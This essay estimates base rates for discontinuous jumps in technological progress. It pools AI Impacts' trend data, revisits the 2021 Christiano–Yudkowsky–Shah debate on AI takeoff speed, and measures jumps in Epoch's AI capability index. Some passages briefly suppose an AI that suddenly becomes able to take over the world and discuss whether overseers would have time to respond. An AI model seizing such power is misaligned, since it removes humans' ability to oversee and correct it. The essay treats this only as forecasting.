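As an illustration, take *α* = 1 and *β* = 1,000, which gives a mean of 0.1% a year, AI Impacts' average for large robust jumps. The 34 smooth years of chess ratings hardly matter, lowering the estimate for chess to 0.097%. Transatlantic message speed, with its two jumps in about 88 years, drops from its own rate of 2.3% a year to 3/1,088, or 0.28%. The record for the tallest structure had one jump in about 11,000 years, which gives 0.017%. For an entirely new trend, the chance of a jump within ten years is

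1 − (*β*/(*β* + 10))^*α*, or about 1%

The model also weights trends in a way that falls between AI Impacts' two yearly figures, one of which weights trends equally and the other by length. To estimate the common mean, the gamma-Poisson model weights each trend roughly in proportion to *t*_*i* × *β*/(*t*_*i* + *β*), which grows with the trend's length but levels off at *β*. With *β* = 1,000, the 11,000-year height record gets about 11 times the weight of the 88-year message record, compared with 125 times when trends are weighted by length.

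As with *κ*, the estimate depends heavily on how similar the forecaster thinks the rates are. A prior with *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 100 has the same mean of 0.1% but allows much larger differences between trends. After a century without a jump, the estimate falls by half to 0.05%, compared with 0.091% under the first prior.

Assuming a constant rate is a weakness, particularly for the height record, because large robust jumps have been far more common since 1800. One fix would be to count only years after 1800 as exposure. Another would be to let *λ*_*i* change between periods, but 14 jumps, several of them from the same events, are too few to estimate many extra parameters.

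### Outliers and the ten pumps

A well-known example of this kind of model estimates the failure rates of ten pumps in a nuclear plant. Each pump has its own rate, and the engineers watched some pumps for much longer than others. The aim is to improve each pump's estimate by using data from the others. *A table of short-period Tausworthe generators for Markov chain quasi-Monte Carlo* (2020) uses a gamma-Poisson version of the problem, with *α* fixed at 1.802 and *β* estimated from the pump data.

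The gamma model can pull the estimated failure rate of a very unusual pump too far towards the others. The weight on the common mean is *β*/(*t*_*i* + *β*), which depends on how long the engineers watched the pump but not on how often it failed. A pump that failed twenty times in a short period therefore gets the same weight on the common mean as one that ran equally long and failed once, even though twenty failures in that time are strong evidence of a high rate.

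*Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh, 1986) addresses this problem. "Empirical Bayes" means estimating the common distribution from all the units and then using it as the prior for each one. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh want the estimate for a pump whose rate is clearly far from the rest to "resist pooling", while the estimates for ordinary pumps still draw on one another's data. *Regression Analysis of Hierarchical Poisson-like Event Rate Data* (Gaver, O'Muircheartaigh and Jacobs, 1990) compares the gamma distribution with one in which the logarithm of the rate follows Student's *t*-distribution. The *t*-distribution's long tails make an extreme rate unusual but not nearly impossible, so the estimate can stay close to the data when they clearly point to such a rate.

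Message speed could be such an outlier. Mixing two gammas is a simple way to give the distribution a heavier tail. Suppose 95% of trends come from the gamma above, with a mean of 0.1% a year, and 5% come from another with a mean of 2% (*α* = 1, *β* = 50). Two jumps in 88 years are about 25 times as probable under the second gamma, which raises the chance that message speed comes from it from 5% to 56%. The estimated rate for message speed rises from 0.28% a year with the single gamma to 1.3% with the mixture. The estimate for chess barely changes, from 0.10% to 0.13%.

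For a new trend, the chance of a jump within ten years goes up from 1.0% to 1.8%. Nearly half of that 1.8% comes from the 5% of trends with high rates, a group whose size and rate I made up for the illustration. AI Impacts' data include at most a few trends like message speed, and the two jumps in message speed come from successive attempts at the same cable. A heavy tail prevents excessive pooling of outliers, but it can also preserve a high estimate that is due to chance.

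The same choice arises with types. The Beta model fixes that choice, since it allows rates near 0% and 100% at low *κ* and makes both very unlikely at high *κ*. An alternative is to mix a high-*κ* distribution for most types with a low-*κ* one for exceptions, but four types would provide almost no data for estimating how common the exceptions are.

### Trends within areas

A better model would also recognise that the trends fall into areas of technology. One version gives each trend *i* its own probability *p*_*i* of a large jump:

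log(*p*_*i*/(1 − *p*_*i*)) = *m* + *u*_type + *v*_area

Here *m* sets the general level, *u* adjusts for the trend's type, and *v* adjusts for its area. Both adjustments come from normal distributions centred on zero, each with its own standard deviation. The three height records that jumped with the Pyramid of Djoser would share one area adjustment, so their agreement could be explained by something about tall structures instead of counting as three pieces of evidence about product features.

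One area can contain trends of different types. In explosives, for example, explosive power by weight is a feature and explosive power per dollar is a value proxy. The formula can handle this because it adds one adjustment for the area and another for the type.

The merged counts used earlier are an extreme case, in which related features always have the same outcome. Under those counts, the estimate for performance proxies is 8% at *κ* = 2 and 19% at *κ* = 10, compared with 10% and 24% without merging. The estimates fall mainly because merging removes more product features with jumps than without, which lowers the average. This change is modest, and merging has a much greater effect on the evidence that types differ.

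The full model would be hard to fit because there are now two standard deviations to estimate from 38 yes-or-no outcomes. Many of the 21 areas have only one trend, so they provide no direct information about how similar trends within an area are. For models with several standard deviations, Gelman suggests adding a level that draws them from a common distribution. This works well in his example, an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation. But with only types and areas, that distribution would have to be estimated from just two standard deviations.

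### Selection

None of these models corrects for AI Impacts' preference for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Partial pooling moves the estimates for the types closer together, but it doesn't remove an error that affects all of them in the same direction.

Suppose a trend with a large jump was three times as likely to enter the collection as a similar trend without one. The true odds of a jump would then be a third of the observed odds. The overall rate would fall from 39% to 18%, and the estimate for performance proxies at *κ* = 2 would fall from 10% to about 3.5%. Collecting more trends in the same way would narrow the intervals without correcting this bias.

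Selection could also create differences between types, since people may notice jumps more easily in some types than in others. If a jump made a product feature five times as likely to enter the collection, the observed 69% would correspond to a true rate of about 31%. If technical features had no such selection, their true rate would be the observed 38%, which is higher than the rate for product features. In a model that estimates *κ* from the observed rates, this difference in selection would appear as a difference in how technologies progress.

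Higgins and colleagues discuss the same problem in medicine, where studies differ both in the true effect and in how biased they are. An analyst can sometimes adjust for bias by comparing weaker studies with better ones. But if every study has a particular bias, the analyst can't learn from that comparison what an unbiased study would have found. AI Impacts' collection has no group of randomly chosen trends to use as an unbiased comparison, so the factor of three or five has to come from outside the 38 trends.

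## The 2021 dispute: 24% for a field, 5% for one moment

People who argue about AI takeoff have mostly used much rougher base rates than these. Before AI Impacts had collected its 38 trends, it wrote a page on whether progress would jump around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work). Its researchers started from an "extremely low base rate" but didn't give a number. They had verified about five jumps by then, including nuclear weapons, rocket cars and high-temperature superconductors. They then considered eleven arguments that a jump is more likely with AGI than with other technologies, and found none of them convincing.

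### How a low base rate sets the burden of proof

One argument is that intelligence may come down to a single simple algorithm. If a technology is simple, people may find it in one or two steps, and if it is also valuable, each step could be a huge advance. AI Impacts replied that society has invented many simple things. Even if simple inventions are unusually prone to jumps, jumps are so rare that the chance for any one simple invention must still be low.

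This reply is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(jump given simple) = P(simple given jump) × P(jump)/P(simple)

The first term on the right is at most 1, so the chance of a jump in a simple technology is at most the base rate divided by the share of technologies that are simple. Suppose a fifth of technologies are simple and 2% of all technologies have a jump. Even if every jump came from a simple technology, only 10% of simple technologies would have one. With a base rate that low, a feature of AGI that could cause a jump can make one likely only if few earlier technologies had that feature. But with a base rate of 24%, Sempere's share of technologies with a big jump, the upper limit in this example is 120%, so the reply doesn't rule out any probability.

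The argument from uneven skills is that a machine can replace a person at a job only when it is good enough at every part of it, and by then it will probably be far better than a person at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for public roads, they may notice bicycles much better than human drivers do, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they become common. AI Impacts again replied that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large jumps are rare, so uneven skills can't cause large jumps often. The researchers added that people can often use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation.

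They said they would reconsider if they had missed jumps of this kind elsewhere. Their later collection contains two, the 1919 flight and the ICBM. In both cases, speed couldn't count until the vehicle had the range to cross the Atlantic. These two cases weaken a reply that relied on such jumps being very rare, though they don't show that the pattern is common.

### Investment against mechanism

In 2021, a group of AI researchers and forecasters argued about jumps in online chats. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was the main defender of gradual progress. In a transcript from that year by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he argues that improving a technology usually takes a lot of work, and that the bigger the reward, the more people are already working on it. In a large industry such as semiconductors or machine learning, many people have already looked for easy improvements,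 so he thinks small ideas with huge effects are rare there. He expects machine learning to get less jumpy as the field grows.

AI Impacts explains the economics with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make such a gun. Bullet speed might jump, but the gun would cost far more, so buyers wouldn't get much more for their money. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

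Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued from how particular systems work. In a second transcript, by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, granting that a slightly worse AI will come before a very powerful one but denying that it must have nearly as much effect. One of his main examples is a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations about one neutron in 22,000 is left. If they produce 1,001, the number of neutrons instead grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. His other main example is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of their impact on the world.

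Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily leave large gains in those abilities untouched. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so they would find such gains early. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a small change in design can bring a wide range of new abilities.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mostly sides with Christiano. Its author doubts the comparison with a nuclear pile because AI research has no equivalent of neutrons dying out. Any AI that can keep improving itself is above the critical point in some sense, so the key factor is how long each improvement takes. The author also puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky. A traveller who has met three cliffs in a thousand miles still needs good evidence before expecting a bigger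 one within the next mile. At that rate, the chance of a cliff of any size in a given mile is about 0.3%.

Yudkowsky objects to such reasoning because people can nearly always find a smooth chart after the fact. The same summary gives the example of a language model whose error in predicting text falls by one point a year. At 80 points the model is useless, and at 79 it can take over the world. The error falls smoothly, but nobody could have predicted the danger from the chart without knowing in advance which score went with which ability.

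Christiano replied that he was willing to make gradualist predictions about measures people do care about, such as the jobs AI does or what people pay for it. He said he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose any measure. They had trouble finding a test because Yudkowsky also expected most measures to grow steadily until a sudden catastrophe.

### Where the 5% comes from

Nobody who mentioned 5% in the 2021 conversation had got it by counting technologies. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, said he would be confused by, for example, the view that AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving out of the blue because machine learning is a fairly efficient market. He then imagined someone in 1800 who learns from an alien that new physics will allow bombs powerful enough to level cities. Bensinger thought that how likely such a bomb was to destroy the Earth as well was a question about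 physics, and that the history of boats and buildings was almost irrelevant to it.

Rohin Shah answered that if 1 technology in 20 in that history had some property, such as a "discontinuous jump in things humans care about", he would start at about 5% for the bomb and adjust as he learned how it worked. He also started at about 5% for AI, and saw no detail that should change his estimate much. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later used the same figure. If he gave more than 5% to this kind of jump, he didn't see how he could give less to the many start-ups that claim they will revolutionise their industries. A hundred such start-ups at 5% each would imply that about five succeed.

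Shah's 5% therefore refers to an overshoot, in which the first system to cross an important threshold is already far beyond it. He used the figure to express a general expectation that things are usually continuous. Even an actual count of 1 in 20 would be weak evidence, because the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 21% under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

Shah said that if he had to justify the expectation, he would point to facts about things like bridges and buildings. These are poor examples of smooth progress, because AI Impacts found eight jumps of ten years or more in bridge spans and even more in structure heights. They are better examples if the property is an immediate large effect on the world, since no bridge or tower had one. Shah did not specify the property, and the right percentage depends heavily on it.

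Shah and Bensinger also disagreed about when to stop using a base rate. Bensinger compared AGI to a bookshop. Most shops don't sell books, but someone who knows they are in a bookshop shouldn't worry about that. Shah imagined a random claim that a woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about her should give the claim a probability below 10%, and should raise it a lot after learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

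These positions are compatible, since Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" would be a good reason to move away from 5% for the bomb. The dispute is over whether AGI involves anything comparable or, as Shah guessed, is more like a scaled-up version of existing AI. Richard Ngo, another participant, added that history could be informative even if bridges and brains work nothing alike, because it can show how rare great leaps of insight are and whether people tend to overestimate how different a new technology is.

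### Sempere's objection and the reply

In the comments on the transcript, Sempere objected that his base rate for big jumps was much higher than the 5% that kept coming up. Shah evidently wrote the long reply to him, because the writer quotes one of Shah's remarks as something he kept saying in the conversation.

Shah called 24% "pretty reasonable" for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but gave four reasons to go a lot lower for AI:

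- The question is about a jump around the point where AI first reaches roughly human level.
- People have worked on AI for 60 years and are putting in a lot of effort, so they have probably found many of the easy gains already.
- Nobody can point to anything that should cause a jump. Shah thinks people could have seen nuclear weapons and spaceflight coming, though he admits this may be hindsight.
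- The jump at issue is far larger than Sempere's "big" ones. It is like the first city-destroying bomb also destroying the Earth.

Together, these would take him "way lower than 5%" if he ignored the possibility that he was wrong. He gave a higher probability to a weaker event, in which the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four years.

Shah also went through Sempere's twelve big jumps, though he warned that he knew very little about most of them. He accepted nuclear weapons, spaceflight and printing, and leaned towards accepting rockets and aluminium. He set aside aviation and PCR because they started from zero, radar because more effort had brought more progress, and the speed of car production because hardly anyone had tried to improve it before. He doubted the transistor, and another commenter supported him with data from the economist William Nordhaus.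 In that data, computations per dollar kept growing at practically the same rate when the MOSFET, the type of transistor Sempere had in mind, appeared in 1959.

That leaves five jumps in 50 technologies, or 10%, which is also Sempere's rounded figure for large robust jumps. But a forecaster who starts from this 10% can't apply Shah's full discount for the effort going into AI, because some jumps were already excluded on the grounds that few people had been working on the problem, while the smooth fields that nobody worked on are still among the 50. If half of the 50 fields had attracted serious effort, the rate for those fields would be 4 in 25, or 16%. This leaves out the jump in printing, where Shah thinks there was little effort.

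### From a field's lifetime to one decade

Shah's first reason is the easiest to put into numbers. If a field has a chance *p* of a jump over *L* years, and the chance is the same every year, then the chance of a jump in a window of *w* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w*/*L*)

If a 24% probability over 150 years is spread evenly over time, the chance in any given decade is 1 − 0.76^(10/150), or about 1.8%. The chance reaches 5% only over a window of 28 years. Sempere's 24% is therefore compatible with 5% for one moment.

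A forecaster needs evidence about AI to raise the probability above 1.8%. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds. A probability of 1.8% means odds of about 1 to 54 and 5% means 1 to 19, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by nearly 3 to reach 5%.

The table shows the ratios needed from three starting points. The lowest starting point is Sempere's 8% for large robust jumps, spread over 150 years. The highest is 3% per decade, the upper end of the 1% to 3% range that AI Impacts' yearly data suggest.

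| Final probability | Starting from 0.6% | Starting from 1.8% | Starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 33% | 90 | 27 | 16 |
| 50% | 180 | 54 | 32 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 490 | 290 |

A ratio of 54 isn't absurd, since three independent arguments that each multiplied the odds by four would give 64. But the usual arguments aren't independent. The gap between chimpanzees and humans, the possibility of one simple algorithm, and the claim that AI will suddenly begin to improve itself all rely on the idea that intelligence has some threshold or core, so anyone who doubts that idea has to lower all three ratios.

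Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His test for a fast takeoff is the early one-year doubling of the world economy that Shah mentioned. Steep but smooth growth could also produce that doubling, so his estimate doesn't mean he had evidence favoring a jump by a factor of 27.

Shah's other reasons lower the odds. For example, if people could see a likely cause before half of all jumps, and almost never saw one when no jump followed, the lack of a visible cause would halve the odds from 1.8% to 0.9%. His point about size is harder to turn into a number. Years of progress don't measure effects on the world, and neither Sempere's labels nor AI Impacts' sizes show how often a jump is comparable to the bomb in his example.

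### Does the chance stay the same?

Using 150 years leaves out most of the long period before 1800 when jumps were rare, but the chance could still change as a field gets older. Sempere's eleven waiting times allow a rough check. Five of the jumps came within the first 65 years, roughly the age of AI in 2021, and the other six came after 92 to 163 years. Leaving out printing, 5 of 49 technologies jumped in the first period, about 1.6% per decade, and 6 of the remaining 44 jumped in the second, about 1.5% per decade.

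The data therefore give no reason to think that a field becomes safe from jumps after 65 years. But eleven jumps are too few to rule out a moderate change in the rate. The calculation also assumes that every technology without a jump is at least 163 years old. Some are younger, so the later rate is somewhat too low.

A more serious problem is that jumps often come with a change in the growth rate, as Grace noticed. The data from AI Impacts include these cases:

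| Record | Associated development | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |
| Flight airspeed | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed | First jet-propelled vehicle | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

If jumps cluster around such changes, 1.8% is an average of quiet decades and active ones. Suppose that a field spends a tenth of its time in active periods and that half of all jumps happen then. The chance of a jump would be about 9% in an active decade and 1% in a quiet one. A forecaster who saw that AI had recently entered a much faster trend would then have some reason to go above 1.8%, provided the change in growth came early enough to serve as a warning. It came early enough for land speed, where later jet vehicles made the jumps, not the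 first one. But the Fairey Delta 2 produced a jump of 19 years and the change in growth on the same flight, which left no time for a warning.

Faster growth also makes a hundred-year jump harder to achieve. For land speed, a century of progress was 180 mph at the old pace and 16,400 mph at the new one. A field's chance of a hundred-year discontinuity can therefore fall when its progress becomes extraordinarily fast.

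### A level of ability instead of a date

Converting the 24% to a probability for one decade assumes that the timing of human-level AI is unrelated to jumps. But a jump might be what takes AI past human level, which would make that decade more likely than an ordinary one to contain a jump. Shah wrote of a jump "at a specific region of the curve", which is a range of ability rather than a period of time.

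For a given level of ability, the relevant figure is the share of progress that comes in jumps, which averaged 38% in AI Impacts' trends with a large robust jump. If 8% to 24% of fields have a jump and the jump covers 38% of their progress, the chance of passing a given level during one is

8% × 38% to 24% × 38%, or about 3% to 9%

This range includes Shah's 5%. The same 24% gives 1.8% for a decade and 9% for a level, so the result depends heavily on the conversion. The range is rough because the size of jumps comes from one collection and their frequency from another, and Sempere's big jumps may be smaller than AI Impacts' large robust ones. It also assumes that human level is equally likely to fall anywhere along the scale. The chance is lower if human level lies in a stretch that many capable teams are working through step by step, as Christiano expects.

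### Time to react

A commenter on Sempere's original post argued that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless for AI risk. The commenter's reason was that with enough archives, hindsight and variables, someone can make nearly any development look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects came too quickly for large groups and their decision-makers. For example, progress in ships can hardly have seemed smooth to the Aztecs, even if it looks smooth on a chart.

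Sempere replied that he hadn't been explaining jumps away. He had counted radar as a jump even though it improved step by step, and radar did affect German decision-makers, whose submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it. He added that if he had been explaining jumps away, 12 in 50 would be a lower bound.

This defends his labels, but answering the commenter's question requires a different count. An exponential trend can rise from a tenth of a dangerous level to that level without any discontinuity, and doing so takes 3.3 doublings. That gives people more than three years to respond if the trend doubles every year, but only about ten days if it doubles every three days, as an epidemic might.

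*Continuity Assumptions* argues that continuity still matters. If progress is continuous, overseers can notice that a critical variable is rising more steeply and slow down or stop for a while. At a true jump, it is usually too late to do either. But overseers also have to use the time they get. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much warning there will be, and Yudkowsky doubts that governments would use it well. He points out that although Covid came in waves that were locally fairly predictable, governments didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

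To get a base rate for how often governments or rivals respond too late, someone would have to record when each technology first showed clear signs of a major effect, when the effect arrived, and how long the response took. Sempere's database has dates for inventions and jumps, but his 24% doesn't measure that rate.

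## AI capability scores since 2023 as the new trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a much broader record of AI progress than chess ratings or ImageNet errors, and a forecaster can apply AI Impacts' method to it while it is still growing. The index combines a model's results on dozens of tests into one score, so people can compare models released years apart even after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

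This record starts with GPT-4, which scored about 126 in March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 or 167 in September 2026, depending on the edition of the index. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 169.8, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### The step to o1-preview

The obvious candidate for a jump is September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The jump sizes below are new calculations, not figures from Epoch or AI Impacts.

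In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the record went from 126.19 (GPT-4) to 130.00 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 135.77. By AI Impacts' formula, its lead over the trend was

(135.77 − 130.00) ÷ 3.0 − 0.23, or about 1.7 years

The smaller o1-mini came out the same day and scored 136.64, which puts it 2.0 years ahead. Neither is close to AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. The full o1 followed in December with a score of 142.67. If we treat the whole climb from 130 as a single advance, it comes to 3.7 years.

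Even the 1.7 years depends on which earlier trend one accepts.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Lead of o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, September 2026 table | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| The same, in an earlier edition (GPT-4 at 125.8, o1-preview at 135.9) | 3.3 | 1.6 years |
| The same, with GPT-4 at 122 | 6.3 | 0.7 years |
| Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models | 6 | 0.7 years |
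| Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 8 | 0.5 years |

The 122 comes from Globaia, a website that charts a more recent version of Epoch's data. The last row uses a longer record. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Starting the series at GPT-4 makes the earlier trend look slow, because it leaves out the step up to GPT-4, which may itself have been a jump. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scores 113 in the September table. If the best model before GPT-4 was about that good, the step to GPT-4 was roughly twice as large as the step to o1-preview.

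The uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone makes the measured size of o1-preview's jump unreliable. Epoch's 90% interval for that score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the score was 120.8, o1-preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If it was 130.1, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and any gain would equal an infinite number of years of progress at that rate. It's hard to see how this jump could count as robust, whatever its size.

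The arbitrary scale is less of a problem for a straight-line trend than for an exponential one. With a straight line, adding 50 to every score or doubling them all would leave the 1.7 years unchanged. An exponential trend depends on where zero is. Fitted to the published scores, it puts o1-preview 1.6 years ahead, but if Epoch had subtracted 120 points from every score, it would put it 1.0 years ahead.

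Changes between editions matter more. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Epoch scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. The September table has Opus 5 at 161.6, Fable 5 at 162.5 and Sol behind both at 161.1, so whether Sol ever set a record depends on the edition. Epoch has since changed the statistics behind the index too. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The scores used to measure a jump should therefore all come from one edition, but those for the September and November records above do not.

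Other indices have the same problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July. Artificial Analysis revised the index in September, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, a score of 59 in November. Because of the revision, the lower score doesn't mean that Anthropic's models got worse.

### Calendar years on a fast trend

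Since 2024 the Epoch record has risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a ten-year jump would be a gain of 150 points at once, and a hundred-year jump would be 1,500. One of the weakest models in Epoch's table, a version of StableLM from April 2023, scores 54. Fable 5.2 scores 119 points higher, so even a single jump from one to the other would be too small to count as a moderate discontinuity.

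On the slower trend before o1-preview, a ten-year jump in September 2024 would have required a score of about 161, which GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April 2026. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro 19 months earlier, AI Impacts' method would have counted it as a moderate discontinuity. A jump of similar size today would fall far short of ten years' progress on the current, faster trend, although it would presumably matter more because the models are now far more capable.

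For AI takeoff, a jump equal to months of progress could be important. Six months of progress is about 7.5 points, and a developer who gained that much in one release would leave rivals and governments with half a year less to prepare. But the historical base rates can't be used to estimate the probability of such a small jump, because they count only jumps of at least ten years of progress. Lowering that threshold to six months would be pointless for bridges or buildings, where almost any new record would qualify.

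One alternative is to compare each gain with the other gains in the same trend. Grace suggests something similar when she asks how the sizes of steps in a trend are distributed, since the small steps might reveal the chance of a rare large one. From GPT-4 to Fable 5, the September table has 17 new records, with o1-preview and o1-mini counted as one. In order, they raised the score by

{0.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 6.6, 6.0, 2.0, 2.4, 0.5, 2.5, 0.3, 2.8, 2.0, 1.2, 2.3, 3.2, 0.8}

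The median gain is 2.0 points, and the two steps in the o1 series are each about three times that. No other gain exceeds 3.2 points. The o1 series therefore stands out clearly when gains are measured in points, though it barely does when they are measured in years.

These gains also give a rough estimate of the chance of a 15-point jump, which is a year of progress at the current pace. If the gains follow an exponential distribution with the observed mean of 2.1 points, about one record in 1,100 would be that large. A power law, in which the chance of a large step falls off more slowly, gives about one in 175 when fitted to the eight gains of at least two points. At seven records a year, the rate since late 2024, the chance of such a jump is 0.6% a year under the exponential and 4% under the power law. Seventeen gains are too few to show which curve is right, and the power law's heavy tail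 comes mostly from two models in the same series.

A jump of less than about 3 points on the index, or two to three months of progress, would also be difficult to distinguish from noise, because Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 extends that far either way.

### Updating on a quiet record

If a forecaster ignores the problem with units and notes that this record contains no large robust discontinuity, how much should that lower their probability for a future one?

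With the gamma-Poisson model, the forecaster can start from a Gamma(1, 1000) prior, which has a mean of 0.1% a year. From March 2023 to November 2026 is about 3.7 years, so the new estimate is

(1 + 0)/(1,000 + 3.7), or 0.0996% a year

Almost nothing has changed. But the forecaster could instead use AI Impacts' rate per data point, with a Beta(0.5, 35) prior, which has a mean of 1.4% per record. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 seem to have set records after the 17 in the table, for a total of 21. The estimate becomes

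0.5/(0.5 + 35 + 21), or 0.9% per record

With 24 records the figure would be 0.8%, so the exact count makes little difference. The forecaster has now cut the estimate by more than a third while using the same models and the same period.

The difference comes from how much history each prior represents. The first is equivalent to a thousand earlier years, so adding 3.7 years barely changes it. The second is equivalent to 35.5 earlier records, and AI has added 21 more in under four years because companies release new models so often. Counting years treats AI's recent history as a short observation of a slow process, while counting records treats it as a long series of trials, each of which could have produced a jump.

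The forecasts differ even more than the updates. If records continue at the same pace, there will be about 57 in the next ten years. The per-record model then gives a 30% chance of at least one large robust discontinuity, while the yearly model gives 1%.

Neither update should change anyone's estimate much, because the index has the same problem as the ImageNet error rate. A hundred-year jump has been practically impossible since 2023, as it would have required at least 300 points even at the slow early pace. The fall from 1.4% to 0.9% comes from counting 21 records as 21 chances for a jump, when realistically there were none.

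A fairer test would remeasure AI Impacts' 38 trends in a unit that suits both slow and fast trends, such as the ratio of each gain to the median gain. The forecaster could then count how often a record's gain exceeds the median by a factor of three, or thirty, and compare AI directly. AI could at least fail this test, although frequent small releases would lower the median and make an ordinary advance look exceptional.

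### A faster trend without a ten-year jump

The clearest change in the index came in April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, growth in the best score sped up by about 90%, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. Epoch also finds that growth in the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. It notes that both changes roughly coincide with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

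In AI Impacts' data, 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change in growth had a jump at the same time, while at most 6 of the other 23 trends had any jump. The Epoch index doesn't fit this pattern, because its growth nearly doubled without a ten-year jump.

Part of the historical pattern is simple arithmetic, though. Suppose that growth becomes *g* times as fast, and that the next record comes after a gap of Δ*t* years. The new record then represents *g* × Δ*t* years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the elapsed time gives

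apparent jump = (*g* − 1) × Δ*t*

A large enough change in the growth rate therefore creates a discontinuity by itself. In the extreme case of light intensity, Grace reports that the record rose by about half a percent a year until around 1943, then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years. On a logarithmic scale that is about 130 times as fast, so records a month apart would be enough to produce a ten-year jump. If progress sped up by 90%, records would have to be 11 years apart to produce the same jump, but AI records are usually a couple of months apart.

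The formula gives an apparent jump of about 0.2 years for the twelve weeks before o1-preview. The actual lead was 0.5 years on Epoch's pre-2024 trend, so the faster growth explains less than half of it. AI showed the usual combination of a jump and a new rate of progress, though the jump was too small to meet AI Impacts' threshold. But the 14 trends are no reason to expect another jump now, because their jumps came with the change in growth rather than later.

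It's also unclear whether the industry as a whole sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in November 2026, nostalgebraist separates the record by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change that year. Their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and they then took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, and objects to the popular explanation that AI coding agents have begun to speed up AI research.

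The September table fits this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. Both rates depend on their end points. The second covers only nine months, so one strong model at the end can raise it considerably.

Grace describes the same shape in altitude records, where the trend changed when rockets took the lead. As with the ICBM, someone who tracked rockets separately could have predicted the change, and forecasters of AI progress have the same reason to track each company separately.

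### Single tests can leap

Scores on individual tests jump far more than the index does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, both on the foundation's standard setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%, but that setup had extra features for managing the model's memory, so the score doesn't belong in the same series. Over those six months, the Epoch record rose by about 8 points, almost exactly its usual pace.

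Epoch's model of the index assumes that the expected score on each test follows an S-shaped curve as general capability rises. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability can take models from failing nearly everything on a test to passing most of it, so a leap in that test's scores can happen without a leap in general capability.

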